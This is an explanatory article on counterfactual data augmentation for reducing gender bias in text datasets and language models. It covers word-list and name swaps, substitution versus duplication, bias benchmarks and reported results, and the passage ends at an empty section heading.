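# Counterfactual data augmentation for reducing bias in text datasets: hand-written rules and learned generators

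## Biased training text and the idea of adding altered copies

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a way of changing the text that a language model or text classifier learns from. For example, if a training text mentions a man, CDA adds a copy that changes the man to a woman and leaves everything else the same. It does the reverse for texts that mention women. The copies are called counterfactual because they show what the text would look like if the person in it belonged to another group. Researchers first used the method against gender stereotypes and later extended it to other attributes, such as race and age. They have made the copies with word lists, by hand and with neural models. Much of the research examines whether better-written copies give fairer models, and whether copies of any kind reduce the stereotypes that language models reproduce.

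Two kinds of harm motivate this work. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) separates representational harms, such as text that repeats a demeaning or narrow picture of a group, from allocational harms, where a system hands out opportunities unfairly, for instance by ruling people out of a job. A model can improve on one without changing on the other, so the measures described below come in different kinds.

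### How word counts become bias

A language model learns by predicting words, and training adjusts it to make the words that actually occur more probable. Suppose that a corpus contains 100 sentences about a nurse, that 90 of them go on with "she" and 10 with "he", and that nothing else in the sentences helps to tell which pronoun comes next. If the model gives "she" the probability q, its average loss (the penalty that training tries to lower) is

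−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

The loss is smallest at q = 0.9, where it is about 0.33. A model with no preference, at q = 0.5, would have a loss of 0.69. So ordinary training pushes the model to a nine-to-one preference, and it does not distinguish a rule of grammar from a habit of the people who wrote the text.

Real corpora have skews of this sort. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the open corpus used to train the language model OLMo 7B, and counted the gendered words that shared a sentence with the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%. They then gave the model neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and counted the gendered words in its output. On a scale from 0 (an even split between the genders) to 0.5 (only one gender appears),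 the skew averaged 0.25 in the corpus and rose to 0.35 in the model's output.

That holds for a base model, one that has only been pretrained. Developers then train it further on example conversations and preferences, and after this post-training the link between counts and behaviour is much weaker. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training and 3.14 times as high after the last. Yet the first stage's data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, far too few to explain the shift, and mentioned most of the 15 occupations mainly in connection with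 men. The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted despite the shift. CDA works by changing counts, so the case for it is strongest for pretraining text and small classifiers. Its effect on a model that has gone through post-training can't be predicted from the counts alone.

The same mechanism causes errors that have little to do with job stereotypes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. If the training set had about the same share of toxic comments as the test set, 9.6%, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The classifier lowered its loss by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity, and it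 gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Here "gay" is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The skew is milder in a later and larger collection of 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. By the counts in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), 81% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people are harmless, compared with about 92% of all comments.

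Dixon and colleagues rebalanced the training text by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, that contained the over-represented identity terms. They then tested the classifier on made-up sentences that put many identity terms into the same harmless and hateful phrases. The chance that it ranked a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. With the same number of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, it fell to 0.946, so the gain came from the changed proportions, not the extra volume. But this method depends on finding suitable text. There may be little about male nurses or female welders, and what exists may differ from the rest of the dataset in topic and tone. CDA instead creates the missing examples by altering copies of text already in the dataset.

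### The definition and its variants

The standard definition comes from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. Let D be a dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y its label, and let c be the intervention, the procedure that turns a text into its altered copy. The augmented dataset is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}.

The method depends on the copy keeping the same label, y, as the original. If the label for "The doctor ran because he is late" records that "he" refers to the doctor, the copy's label records that "she" does. Each text and its copy differ in gender but share a label, so gender no longer helps to predict the label across the enlarged dataset, and training does not push the model to rely on it. A language model needs no separate label because it learns to predict the text itself. In that case, the copies balance the associations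 between words. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of pairing "the woman cleaned the kitchen" with "the man cleaned the kitchen", so that "cleaned" and "kitchen" appear equally often with "woman" and "man".

The formula describes two-sided use, in which the model trains on both the originals and the copies, whereas one-sided use trains it on the copies alone. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, tried both on BERT, a widely used language model that fills in hidden words. They trained the two-sided models from scratch on the combined text. For the one-sided version, they took a finished public model and trained it further on only the swapped sentences. This changed the bias scores more, but sometimes went too far, so that the model linked professions to gender in the opposite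 direction. One-sided use also takes less computation because it builds on the original pretraining. In *FairLangProc*, a Python package for fairness methods by Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), the two uses differ only in the data, and one setting determines whether the original is kept beside its copy or replaced by it.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues introduced a third arrangement, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which replaces a random half of the texts with their altered versions. This keeps the dataset the same size and avoids adding near-duplicates.

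### What missed sentences do to the balance

If the intervention swaps the pronoun in all 100 of the earlier sentences about nurses, the copies contain 10 with "she" and 90 with "he". The originals and copies together then have 100 of each.

No intervention handles every sentence. Suppose it recognises 70% of the sentences of each kind and copies only those. From the 90 sentences with "she" it makes 63 copies with "he", and from the 10 with "he" it makes 7 with "she". The union has 170 sentences, of which 90 + 7 = 97, or 57%, contain "she". A model's best prediction therefore goes from nine to one in favour of "she" to about four to three, which greatly reduces the stereotype but does not remove it.

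The remaining imbalance depends on what happens to the sentences that the intervention doesn't recognise, which descriptions of the method often omit. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, describe CDA as adding an altered copy only for sentences with gendered terms. In their two-sided version, Webster and colleagues also added unchanged copies of the sentences without gendered words, which preserves the ratio of gendered to other text. In the example, this duplicates the 30 missed sentences, 27 of them with "she", and the share with "she" rises to 124 of 200, or 62%. Substitution gives the same share on average.

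| What the model trains on | Share of "she" if the intervention recognises all sentences | Share of "she" if it recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90% | 90% |
| Two-sided, copies of recognised sentences | 50% | 57% |
| Two-sided, missed sentences duplicated unchanged | 50% | 62% |
| Substitution of a random half (average) | 50% | 62% |
| One-sided, copies of recognised sentences | 10% | 10% |

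In general, if p is the original share and r is the recognised fraction, the distance from an even split shrinks from p − ½ to (p − ½)(1 − r)/(1 + r) under the first two-sided policy, and to (p − ½)(1 − r) under the second and under substitution. The remaining bias is proportional to the original bias, so the most lopsided words stay the most lopsided. One-sided use can over-correct because the copies alone are as skewed as the originals, but in the other direction (last row of the table), and the result depends on how long one trains on them.

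In practice, the misses cluster rather than falling evenly as the sum assumes. A word list that contains "he" and "actress" but no first names misses every sentence that marks gender by name alone. Webster and colleagues saw the effect when they gave a model sentences to complete, such as "Maria studied ... at college", and counted how many completions per template depended significantly on gender. Two-sided CDA with a word list cut this count from 1.0 to 0.1 for sentences with gendered nouns, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for sentences with names.

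They also found that an intervention can have some effect on words outside its list. They swapped only names that begin with A to M and tested on both halves of the alphabet. When each replacement name came from a randomly chosen gender, the count fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for the swapped names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for the names from N to Z. The arithmetic above is therefore a little too pessimistic, because a model applies some of what it learns about "Maria" to "Natalie". But this effect was small, and it nearly vanished (2.5 to 2.3) when the replacements always came from the opposite gender.

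### Edits that keep the label and edits that flip it

The term "counterfactual" covers two operations with opposite aims, and surveys often group them together. *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI* (Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition above for gender swaps, then cites under the same heading a study in which human annotators made positive film reviews negative with as few changes as possible.

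The gender swap is a label-preserving edit. It changes something that should not affect the label, and the model learns from the pair to ignore it. The rewritten review is a label-flipping edit, which changes the words that should determine the label, so the label changes too. For example, "The plot is gripping and the ending surprised me" becomes "The plot is tedious and the ending bored me". The words "plot" and "ending" now occur once with each label, so only the changed words help the model distinguish the two reviews. If the original data happened to contain more good reviews of horror films than bad ones, the word "horror" would lose its value as a spurious cue in the same way, without anyone having to identify it in advance. With label-preserving edits, somebody must first decide which attribute to neutralise.

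Each kind of altered copy fails when its assumption about the label is wrong. Changing "she" to "he" in a note about a pregnancy produces nonsense. If the group in a hateful comment is changed, the insult may lose its meaning, since many slurs and stereotypes attach to one group only, but the copy is still labeled "toxic". If a reviewer's edit softens a good review without making it bad, the copy is wrongly labeled "bad".

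### Three ways of making the copies

The first methods used rules, which at their simplest swap the words in a list of pairs. Rules need little computation, can process billions of words and do the same thing every time, so anyone can inspect what they will do. They make errors because they match words without considering meaning. English "her" corresponds to "his" in one place and "him" in another, and a rule needs the part of speech to choose. Names are harder. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a manual check of 500 sentences swapped using its word list, of which 22 (4.4%) were wrong. Most of these had a male name with a female pronoun, such as a baseball report that called the pitcher Onelki Garcia "she". This low error rate doesn't count the sentences that the list should have changed but didn't, and by the arithmetic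 above, those are the ones that preserve the bias. The difficulty grows in languages with grammatical gender because, as Saunders and Byrne point out, the rule must find and update every word that refers to the same person.

People can make edits that rules can't, such as changing a name to match the pronoun, or label-flipping edits, which require understanding the text. But they are slow, expensive and not always reliable. For the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then copy it with the smallest edit that made it about an advantaged one. Other workers checked the 2,000 pairs and 490 failed, which is a lot to discard when each pair costs money. Not all of these were editing failures, because the checkers also had to agree that the pair involved a stereotype.

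Learned generators are neural models that write the altered copy, either after training on parallel data (pairs of an original and its altered version) or in response to a prompt. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, present them as the next step after earlier work improved the rules by adding grammatical information and then lists of paired names. A generator uses the whole sentence as context, so it should make pronouns and names agree and handle words that no list contains, and it should cost much less than human editors. But the generator has also learned from skewed text, so it may make unwanted changes. If asked to change a female nurse into a man, it may also change the nurse into a doctor, which restores the association the copy was meant to break. Its mistakes are also harder to audit than those of a word list because the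 same mistake may not recur.

### How studies measure the result

Intrinsic measures of bias use a model's word probabilities or internal representations, while extrinsic measures use its behaviour on a task. Thaler and colleagues note that intrinsic scores may correlate poorly with behaviour on tasks.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) is a benchmark of 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a context and three possible continuations. For "Girls tend to be more ... than boys", they are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, averaged over the target terms. A score of 50 means no overall preference. A model that chose at random would also score 50, so the benchmark adds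 a language modelling score, lms, which is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the unrelated one. The combined score, icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss)/50, runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is ideal. A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 has an icat of 72.

**CrowS-Pairs** has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine types of bias. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words that name the group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyping sentence, and again 50 means no preference. To compute the likelihood, one hides the words the two sentences share, one at a time, has the model compute the probability of each given all the other words, and adds up the logarithms. The group words are never hidden, so a common name such as "John" doesn't make a sentence likelier just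 by being common. In the original test, BERT scored 60.5, RoBERTa 64.1 and ALBERT 67.0. Only 262 of the pairs concern gender. If one treats them as independent draws, a model with no preference would score between 44 and 56 in 95% of cases, so small differences on that part of the benchmark mean little.

**WEAT** and **SEAT** work on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words or sentences. The Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of group words, such as male and female terms A₁ and A₂, and two sets of attribute words, such as mathematics and arts terms W₁ and W₂. For each group word a it computes

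s(a) = (average cosine similarity of a to W₁) − (average cosine similarity of a to W₂),

where cosine similarity is high when two embeddings point in the same direction. The result is an effect size: the mean of s over A₁ minus the mean over A₂, divided by the standard deviation of s over both sets. Zero means no difference in association, and the sign gives the direction. The Sentence Encoder Association Test does the same with short sentences such as "This is a man".

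**The gap in true positive rates** is an extrinsic measure. A classifier's true positive rate for an occupation is the share of people in that occupation whom it identifies correctly. If it recognises 90 of 100 male surgeons from their biographies and 80 of 100 female ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. The usual dataset is Bias-in-Bios, which contains web biographies of people in 28 occupations. Studies either average the gap over occupations or, as Webster and colleagues do, plot it against the share of women in each occupation and report the slope of the line. The slope is zero when errors don't follow the stereotype. The measure also applies to current language models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) took biographies without names or gendered pronouns, inserted one of 470 first names into each and asked a model for the occupation. The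 true positive rate was higher when the gender people associate with the name matched the stereotype of the job.

For toxicity classifiers, the corresponding quantity is the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags. Dixon and colleagues compute this rate for each identity term and add up the absolute differences from the overall rate. A classifier scores zero if it flags harmless comments equally often whatever group they mention.

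## Exchanging gendered words from a list

Lu and colleagues tested the simplest kind of rule, which swaps words using a list of male and female pairs, on a language model and two coreference resolution models. Coreference resolution is the task of identifying which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, such as whether "she" means the doctor or the nurse in a sentence that mentions both. A model that associates nurses with women will sometimes link the pronoun to the wrong person.

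### The naive swap and the grammatical swap

Lu and colleagues chose 124 pairs by hand. Most are unsurprising, such as "king" and "queen" or "son-in-law" and "daughter-in-law". Others pair a word that now applies to anyone with an old-fashioned word for a woman, such as "manager" with "manageress" and "governor" with "matron". A program that follows the list turns "she is the manager" into "he is the manageress". The list also lacks "himself" and "herself", so "he taught himself" would become "she taught himself".

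Their naive swap replaces every occurrence of a listed word. Their grammatical swap uses part-of-speech tags to decide whether "her" should become "his" or "him", and it leaves a gendered word alone if the word refers to the same person as a proper noun, so that Queen Elizabeth doesn't become King Elizabeth. The last three examples below adapt sentences from *It's All in the Name*.

| Original | Naive swap | Grammatical swap |
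|---|---|---|
| The doctor ran because he is late. | The doctor ran because she is late. | The doctor ran because she is late. |
| Her teacher was proud of her. | His teacher was proud of his. (if "her" always becomes "his") | His teacher was proud of him. |
| Elizabeth knew that she was queen. | Elizabeth knew that he was king. | unchanged |
| Tom is rich, and he is a powerful executive. | Tom is rich, and she is a powerful executive. | unchanged |

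The naive swap spoils the sentences about the teacher and Elizabeth. The grammatical swap handles both but fails on the sentence about Tom, because the powerful executive is still a man in its copy. The naive swap's copy of that sentence reads oddly, but it puts "she" next to "executive".

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that the grammatical swap can therefore strengthen a bias, since the enlarged training text contains Tom's sentence twice. But the other sentences are copied too, so duplicating some sentences unchanged usually weakens the correction without reversing it. The share of "he" in sentences about executives rises only if the sentences without names used "she" more often than "he". Otherwise it falls or stays the same. In news and encyclopedia articles, where most sentences about executives probably name the person, the share may hardly fall.

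The grammatical swap also requires knowing who each word refers to. The coreference dataset already had labels for this, since models are trained to predict it, but ordinary text doesn't. To apply the swap to Wikipedia, Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran an automatic coreference program over the articles, and such programs may make stereotyped mistakes too.

### Results for three models

To measure bias, Lu and colleagues put 64 occupations into 20 template sentences, such as "The [occupation] ate because he was hungry", and made a second version of each with "she". A coreference model gives a score s to the link between the pronoun and the occupation. The bias for an occupation o is the average difference over the templates,

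b(o) = average of [s(o, he) − s(o, she)],

and the aggregate bias is the average size of b(o) over all occupations, ignoring the sign. For the language model there are four templates, such as "He is a ...", and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the occupation comes next.

They compared the swap with embedding debiasing, an earlier method that edits a model's word embeddings so that gender-neutral words are no longer associated more with one gender. They trained the coreference models on 2,408 documents totalling 1.3 million words. The models' accuracy is measured by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's links that are correct with the share of true links it finds. For the language model, the table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better.

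| Model | Treatment | F1 or perplexity | Aggregate bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference model of Lee et al. | none | 67.20 | 3.00 |
| | embedding debiasing | 67.10 | 2.03 |
| | grammatical swap | 67.40 | 1.03 |
| | both | 67.10 | 0.51 |
| Coreference model of Clark and Manning | none | 69.10 | 2.95 |
| | grammatical swap | 69.02 | 0.93 |
| | swap, embeddings debiased before training | 68.50 | 0.72 |
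| | swap, embeddings debiased after training | 66.12 | 2.03 (reversed) |
| | swap, embeddings debiased before and after | 65.88 | 2.89 (reversed) |
| Language model | none | 83.39 | 0.054 |
| | embedding debiasing after training | 1128.15 | 0.015 |
| | grammatical swap | 84.03 | 0.029 |
| | naive swap | 83.63 | 0.008 |

In both coreference models, the swap removed about two thirds of the measured bias with almost no loss of accuracy, and in the Lee model it did better than embedding debiasing. The two methods worked together as long as the embeddings were debiased before training. Clark and Manning's model adjusts its embeddings during training, so they can also be debiased afterwards. Combining the swap with debiasing after training brought the bias back in the opposite direction. When the embeddings were debiased both before and after training, this reversed bias was almost as large as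 the bias in the untreated model.

Lu and colleagues also report the signed average for this model, where a positive number means a preference for "he". After the swap and late debiasing it was −2.03, the same size as the unsigned average. The two can match in size only if every occupation leaned the same way, so the model now preferred "she" for plumbers as well as nurses.

The untreated model's signed average was 2.74, close to its unsigned average of 2.95, which means that it leaned towards "he" for nearly every job. The lean towards "he" contributed about 2.85 to the unsigned average, and the lean towards "she" about 0.11. With the swap, these became 0.50 and 0.43. So in this model the swap mostly removed a general lean towards the male pronoun. The remaining bias was smaller and divided between male-leaning and female-leaning jobs, which is closer to what people usually mean by a stereotype.

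In the language model, the naive swap cut the bias by 85% and the grammatical swap cut it by 46%, but the bias was small to begin with. The original logarithmic difference of 0.054 means that a typical occupation was about 5.5% more likely after one gender's words than after the other's. The naive swap reduced this to 0.8% and the grammatical swap to 2.9%. The model was also small, trained on 36,718 sentences, of which about 7,579 contained a gendered word.

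Lu and colleagues also tracked bias during training. In models trained without the swap, bias grew as the loss fell, as one would expect if stereotypes help predict the text. The swap limited that growth, and with the naive version, the language model's bias rose early and then fell back to almost zero.

### Training and testing with the same words

The naive swap's 85% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lu and colleagues also used the naive swap to make the pairs of test sentences. The training copies balance "he" against "she" and "man" against "woman", and the test measures whether the model treats these same words alike. They acknowledge that one would expect the naive swap to remove the bias completely on such a test. The result confirms that the model picked up the new word counts, but it can't reveal bias conveyed by first names, hobbies or a style of description. They also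 picked the occupations by hand and included "fisherman" among the supposedly neutral ones.

In *It's All in the Name*, an outside comparison, Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word embeddings on swapped news text and on swapped Wikipedia text, then tested them with WEAT, an association test where zero means no bias.

| Text | Test | No swap | Naive | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | art and mathematics | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
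| News | arts and sciences | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| Wikipedia | art and mathematics | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.52 |
| Wikipedia | arts and sciences | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.57 |

On news text the naive swap again did better, which fits the idea that the grammatical swap leaves too many sentences about named people unchanged. On Wikipedia neither swap had much effect, although these tests use pronouns and common gendered words. The measure may partly explain this, because a WEAT score is relative and doesn't change if a swap shrinks every association by the same factor.

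Webster and colleagues' two-sided swap did little for sentences with names, and its effect in their other tests of BERT also depended on the word list. In one test, built from gendered words that the swap had exchanged, BERT rated the similarity of pairs such as "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking". The correlation between its ratings and the real share of women in each job fell from 0.56 to 0.06. On the real biographies of Bias-in-Bios, the slope for the gap in true positive rates did not improve, going from 0.29 to 0.32. They caution that some of the biographies have wrong labels. But a biography also contains many hints of gender that no list of word pairs covers, and this test is the closest to a real use.

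Another reason for caution is that Lu and colleagues give one number for each treatment, and chance plays a large part in how biased a model turns out. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training text. They built coreference models on top of these BERT models and tested them on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations. The correlation between a model's choices and the real gender balance of the jobs ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, although accuracy hardly varied. Comparing one untreated model with one treated model could therefore exaggerate, hide or reverse the treatment's effect by chance.

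Sellam and colleagues trained 25 BERT models for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped pronouns, and the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Accuracy went from 62.6% to 62.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Training new models on the swapped text from the beginning gave a correlation of 0.192, but the further reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). Swapping pronouns therefore reduces this kind of bias in BERT, but more than half of the correlation remains after the additional training, and a little less than half remains after training from the beginning.

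### WinoBias

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, developed gender swapping independently of Lu and colleagues and tested it on WinoBias, a benchmark they created with 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Each sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to identify which occupation the pronoun refers to.

In the easier type of sentence, grammar helps to show whom the pronoun refers to. In "The farmer visited the librarian and asked him about the library hours", "him" must be the librarian. In the harder type, only knowledge of the world helps, as in "The lawyer paid the cleaner because she had done a good job". Every sentence also has a version with the other pronoun. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the majority gender in the occupation it refers to, according to US labour statistics, and anti-stereotypical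 otherwise. Since 84% of librarians in these statistics are women, "asked her" is pro-stereotypical and "asked him" is anti-stereotypical. A model passes if it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

The models learned from OntoNotes, a collection of texts with coreference labels. More than 80% of the people it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely to contain a job title as mentions of women. To balance the data, Zhao and colleagues swapped gendered words using pairs they collected from crowdworkers. Five workers saw each phrase and, if it was gendered, rewrote it for the other gender. A program then extracted the most common replacements.

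They dealt with named people by hiding the names. An automatic tool replaces each name with a code, so that "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2", in the example given by *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019). Nothing in the sentence then contradicts the new gender, and nothing has to stay unswapped. The drawback is that the model trains on text without names. These are the results on the development half of WinoBias for the same Lee model that Lu and colleagues used, where the gap is the F1 score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones, ignoring the sign:

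| Training | F1 on OntoNotes | Gap, harder type | Gap, easier type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 67.7 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names hidden | 66.4 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Names hidden, debiased embeddings | 66.5 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names hidden, swapped copies added | 66.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three | 66.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Most of the small loss in accuracy came from hiding the names. Adding the swapped copies lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and closed most of the gap. On the held-out test half, the three measures together reduced the gap from 27.2 to 2.1 points for the harder type and from 11.3 to 0.4 for the easier one.

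On the harder test sentences, the F1 score rose from 47.7 to 60.3 for anti-stereotypical cases and fell from 74.9 to 62.4 for pro-stereotypical ones. The average stayed at 61.3 because the model stopped relying on gender but didn't get better at using the other clues, and it lost the right answers that the stereotype used to lead it to. The result is still fairer, since the errors no longer fall mainly on people in unexpected jobs.

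The swap did much less for an older system that relies on hand-designed features. With names hidden, adding swapped copies only reduced its gaps from 9.1 to 7.7 and from 13.5 to 9.6. This system looks up how often each noun phrase is male or female in an external table, and when Zhao and colleagues balanced that table instead, the gaps fell to 0.2 and 3.6. Changing the training text can't do much about bias that comes from another source. Pretrained word embeddings are another such source, which is probably why the Lee model needed both treatments.

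WinoBias is also a deliberately hard test. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents, the Lee model's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, even without debiasing. The stereotype had little effect on the model when the text contained enough other evidence.

Newer language models still show the gap. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on the WinoBias sentences, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The difference in accuracy was 29.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 for Qwen2.5-32B, and 20.0 and 11.5 for the two smaller Qwen models. These numbers are only roughly comparable with the F1 gaps from 2018, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) raises the concern that newer models' training data may include the benchmark.

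Swapping pronouns also affects these models. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to a saved intermediate state of a language model, changed the pronouns in the documents it would see next that mentioned certain professions, and repeated that stretch of pretraining. Everything else stayed the same, so any change must come from the edited documents. The WinoBias gap narrowed, but the experiment indicated that pronouns near professions are not its only cause. An earlier experiment of this kind, in *Pythia* (2023), swapped pronouns during pretraining and found no major loss of accuracy on LAMBADA, a general language benchmark.

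### One corpus with two opposite biases

A word list can also be used to strengthen a stereotype, which allows a cleaner experiment than comparing swapped text with the original. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2024) created two versions of the same text with opposite biases. It used 16 pairs of gendered words and 41 attribute words, some stereotypically female, such as "nurse" and "poetry", and others stereotypically male, such as "surgeon" and "physics". The text consisted of the 164,524 sentences in English Wikipedia that contained exactly one gendered word and one attribute word.

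The stereotypical version keeps the sentences that matched the stereotype and swaps the gendered word in the others, so "The woman studied physics" would become "The man studied physics". The anti-stereotypical version does the reverse. The two versions therefore differ only in their gendered words, and each edited association is stereotypical in one and anti-stereotypical in the other. The swap is as crude as the naive one because the list has "she" but not "her", so "she sold her novel" would become "he sold her novel".

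They trained BERT further on each version, mixed with an equal number of neutral sentences, and hid the gendered words and attribute words more often than other words so that the model had to practise predicting them. Averaged over four runs, the results were:

| Measure (value for no bias) | Stereotypical text | Anti-stereotypical text |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, sciences and arts (0) | 0.93 | −0.75 |
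| StereoSet, gender items (50) | 61.03 | 58.86 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender items (50) | 57.92 | 52.77 |
| Perplexity | 5.57 | 5.57 |

The two models have opposite biases of similar size on WEAT, and they predict text equally well. So neither direction of bias is more natural for the model, and ordinary quality measures don't show which one it has learned.

The models also differ very little internally. Lutz and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from each model and retrained the rest, to find which ones it could do without. The results differed between the two models for fewer than 0.5% of the weights. Changing only these weights moved a model's bias towards that of its counterpart, while changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. Other weights also contribute to the bias. When the researchers instead changed the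 weights whose values differed most between the models, the effect kept growing until they had changed 20 to 40% of the weights.

The swap looks less effective on StereoSet. The model trained on anti-stereotypical text still preferred the stereotype in almost 59% of cases, only about two points less than the model trained on stereotypical text. Lutz and colleagues attribute this to the range of stereotypes each test covers. The WEAT test uses many of the words they had edited, including "physics", "poetry" and "Shakespeare", whereas StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs cover a much wider range of stereotypes. Training on text that contradicted the stereotype in every edited sentence reversed the associations of the listed words but left most others in place.

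## Better rules: personal names and grammatical gender

Swapping listed words fails on sentences about named people, because "Tom" has no partner on the list. It would fail far more often in Spanish or Hebrew, where other words in the sentence must match a noun's gender. In 2019, Hall Maudslay and colleagues extended the English swap to first names and changed how the altered texts enter the dataset. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues built a swap that also adjusts the words around the noun (*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, 2019).

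### Substitution instead of duplication

Two-sided augmentation can double the text, and most words in a copy are the same as in the original. Almost every word count then becomes even, and almost no word occurs only once. The vocabulary also becomes too small for the length of the text. By Heaps' law, an empirical rule, a text of n words contains about K·n^β distinct words, where K and β depend on the kind of text. If β is 0.5, a natural text of twice the length has about 41% more distinct words, whereas a duplicated text has hardly any more.

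Hall Maudslay and colleagues thought it safer to avoid such unnatural statistics, though they could not predict what harm these would do. Duplicating text is likely to affect how rare words are handled. Their embedding program ignored words with fewer than ten occurrences, since a word's meaning is hard to learn from a few examples. With duplicated text, a word needs only five original occurrences to reach that threshold, although the copies add almost no information.

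Counterfactual data substitution (CDS) avoids the problem because it replaces texts instead of adding to them. Each document is chosen at random to be either swapped in full or left unchanged, so nobody changes gender halfway through. Training also takes about half as long as on a doubled dataset. The saving grows with the number of attributes swapped, since duplicating the data for three attributes would produce eight versions of each text.

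The drawback is that the genders balance only on average. If a rare word occurs in four documents, all about men, there is a one in eight chance that the program swaps all four or none, so that the word still appears with only one gender. A word that occurs only in a single long biography will always have this problem. For common words, the imbalance hardly matters.

### Choosing a partner for each name

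The names come from the US Social Security Administration, which publishes the first names and genders on card applications for people born after 1879. It is hard to decide which name should replace which. If the common name "James" always became the rare name "Sybil", "Sybil" would occur mostly in sentences that used to be about men, and a model could learn to treat it as a male name. If "John" became "Taylor", which both men and women use, many copies would still seem to be about a man. The swap also works in reverse, so a man called Taylor would become John while his pronoun changed from "he" to "she".

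A name's partner therefore has to be about as common and about as strongly gendered as the name itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues treated each name as a point with two coordinates, the number of people of its main gender who have it and the number of people of the other gender who do. They then paired the names using the Hungarian method, which finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance between points.

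Pairing the closest names first does not always give the smallest total distance. Suppose two names belong to 10,000 and 6,000 men and no women, and two others belong to 7,000 and 1,000 women and no men. The closest pair is 6,000 and 7,000, but choosing it leaves 10,000 with 1,000, for a total distance of 10,000. Pairing 10,000 with 7,000 and 6,000 with 1,000 gives a total of 8,000.

The result was 2,500 pairs of names, in addition to the 124 pairs of words from the 2018 list. A program uses context to classify words such as "Rose" and "Mark" as names or ordinary words. Because the name now changes together with the pronoun, the method no longer needs to exempt sentences about named people or work out whom each pronoun refers to. The sentence about Tom, the powerful executive, becomes a consistent sentence about a woman.

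The altered text can still be false. For example, a passage about Queen Elizabeth becomes one about a king who never existed. This does little harm if the aim is to balance associations between words, but it matters for tasks that depend on facts. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, give the example of a question asking what year Adam Smith was born. Changing the name to Bessie Smith changes the answer, so the swap does not preserve the label.

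### Which treatment reduced the hidden bias

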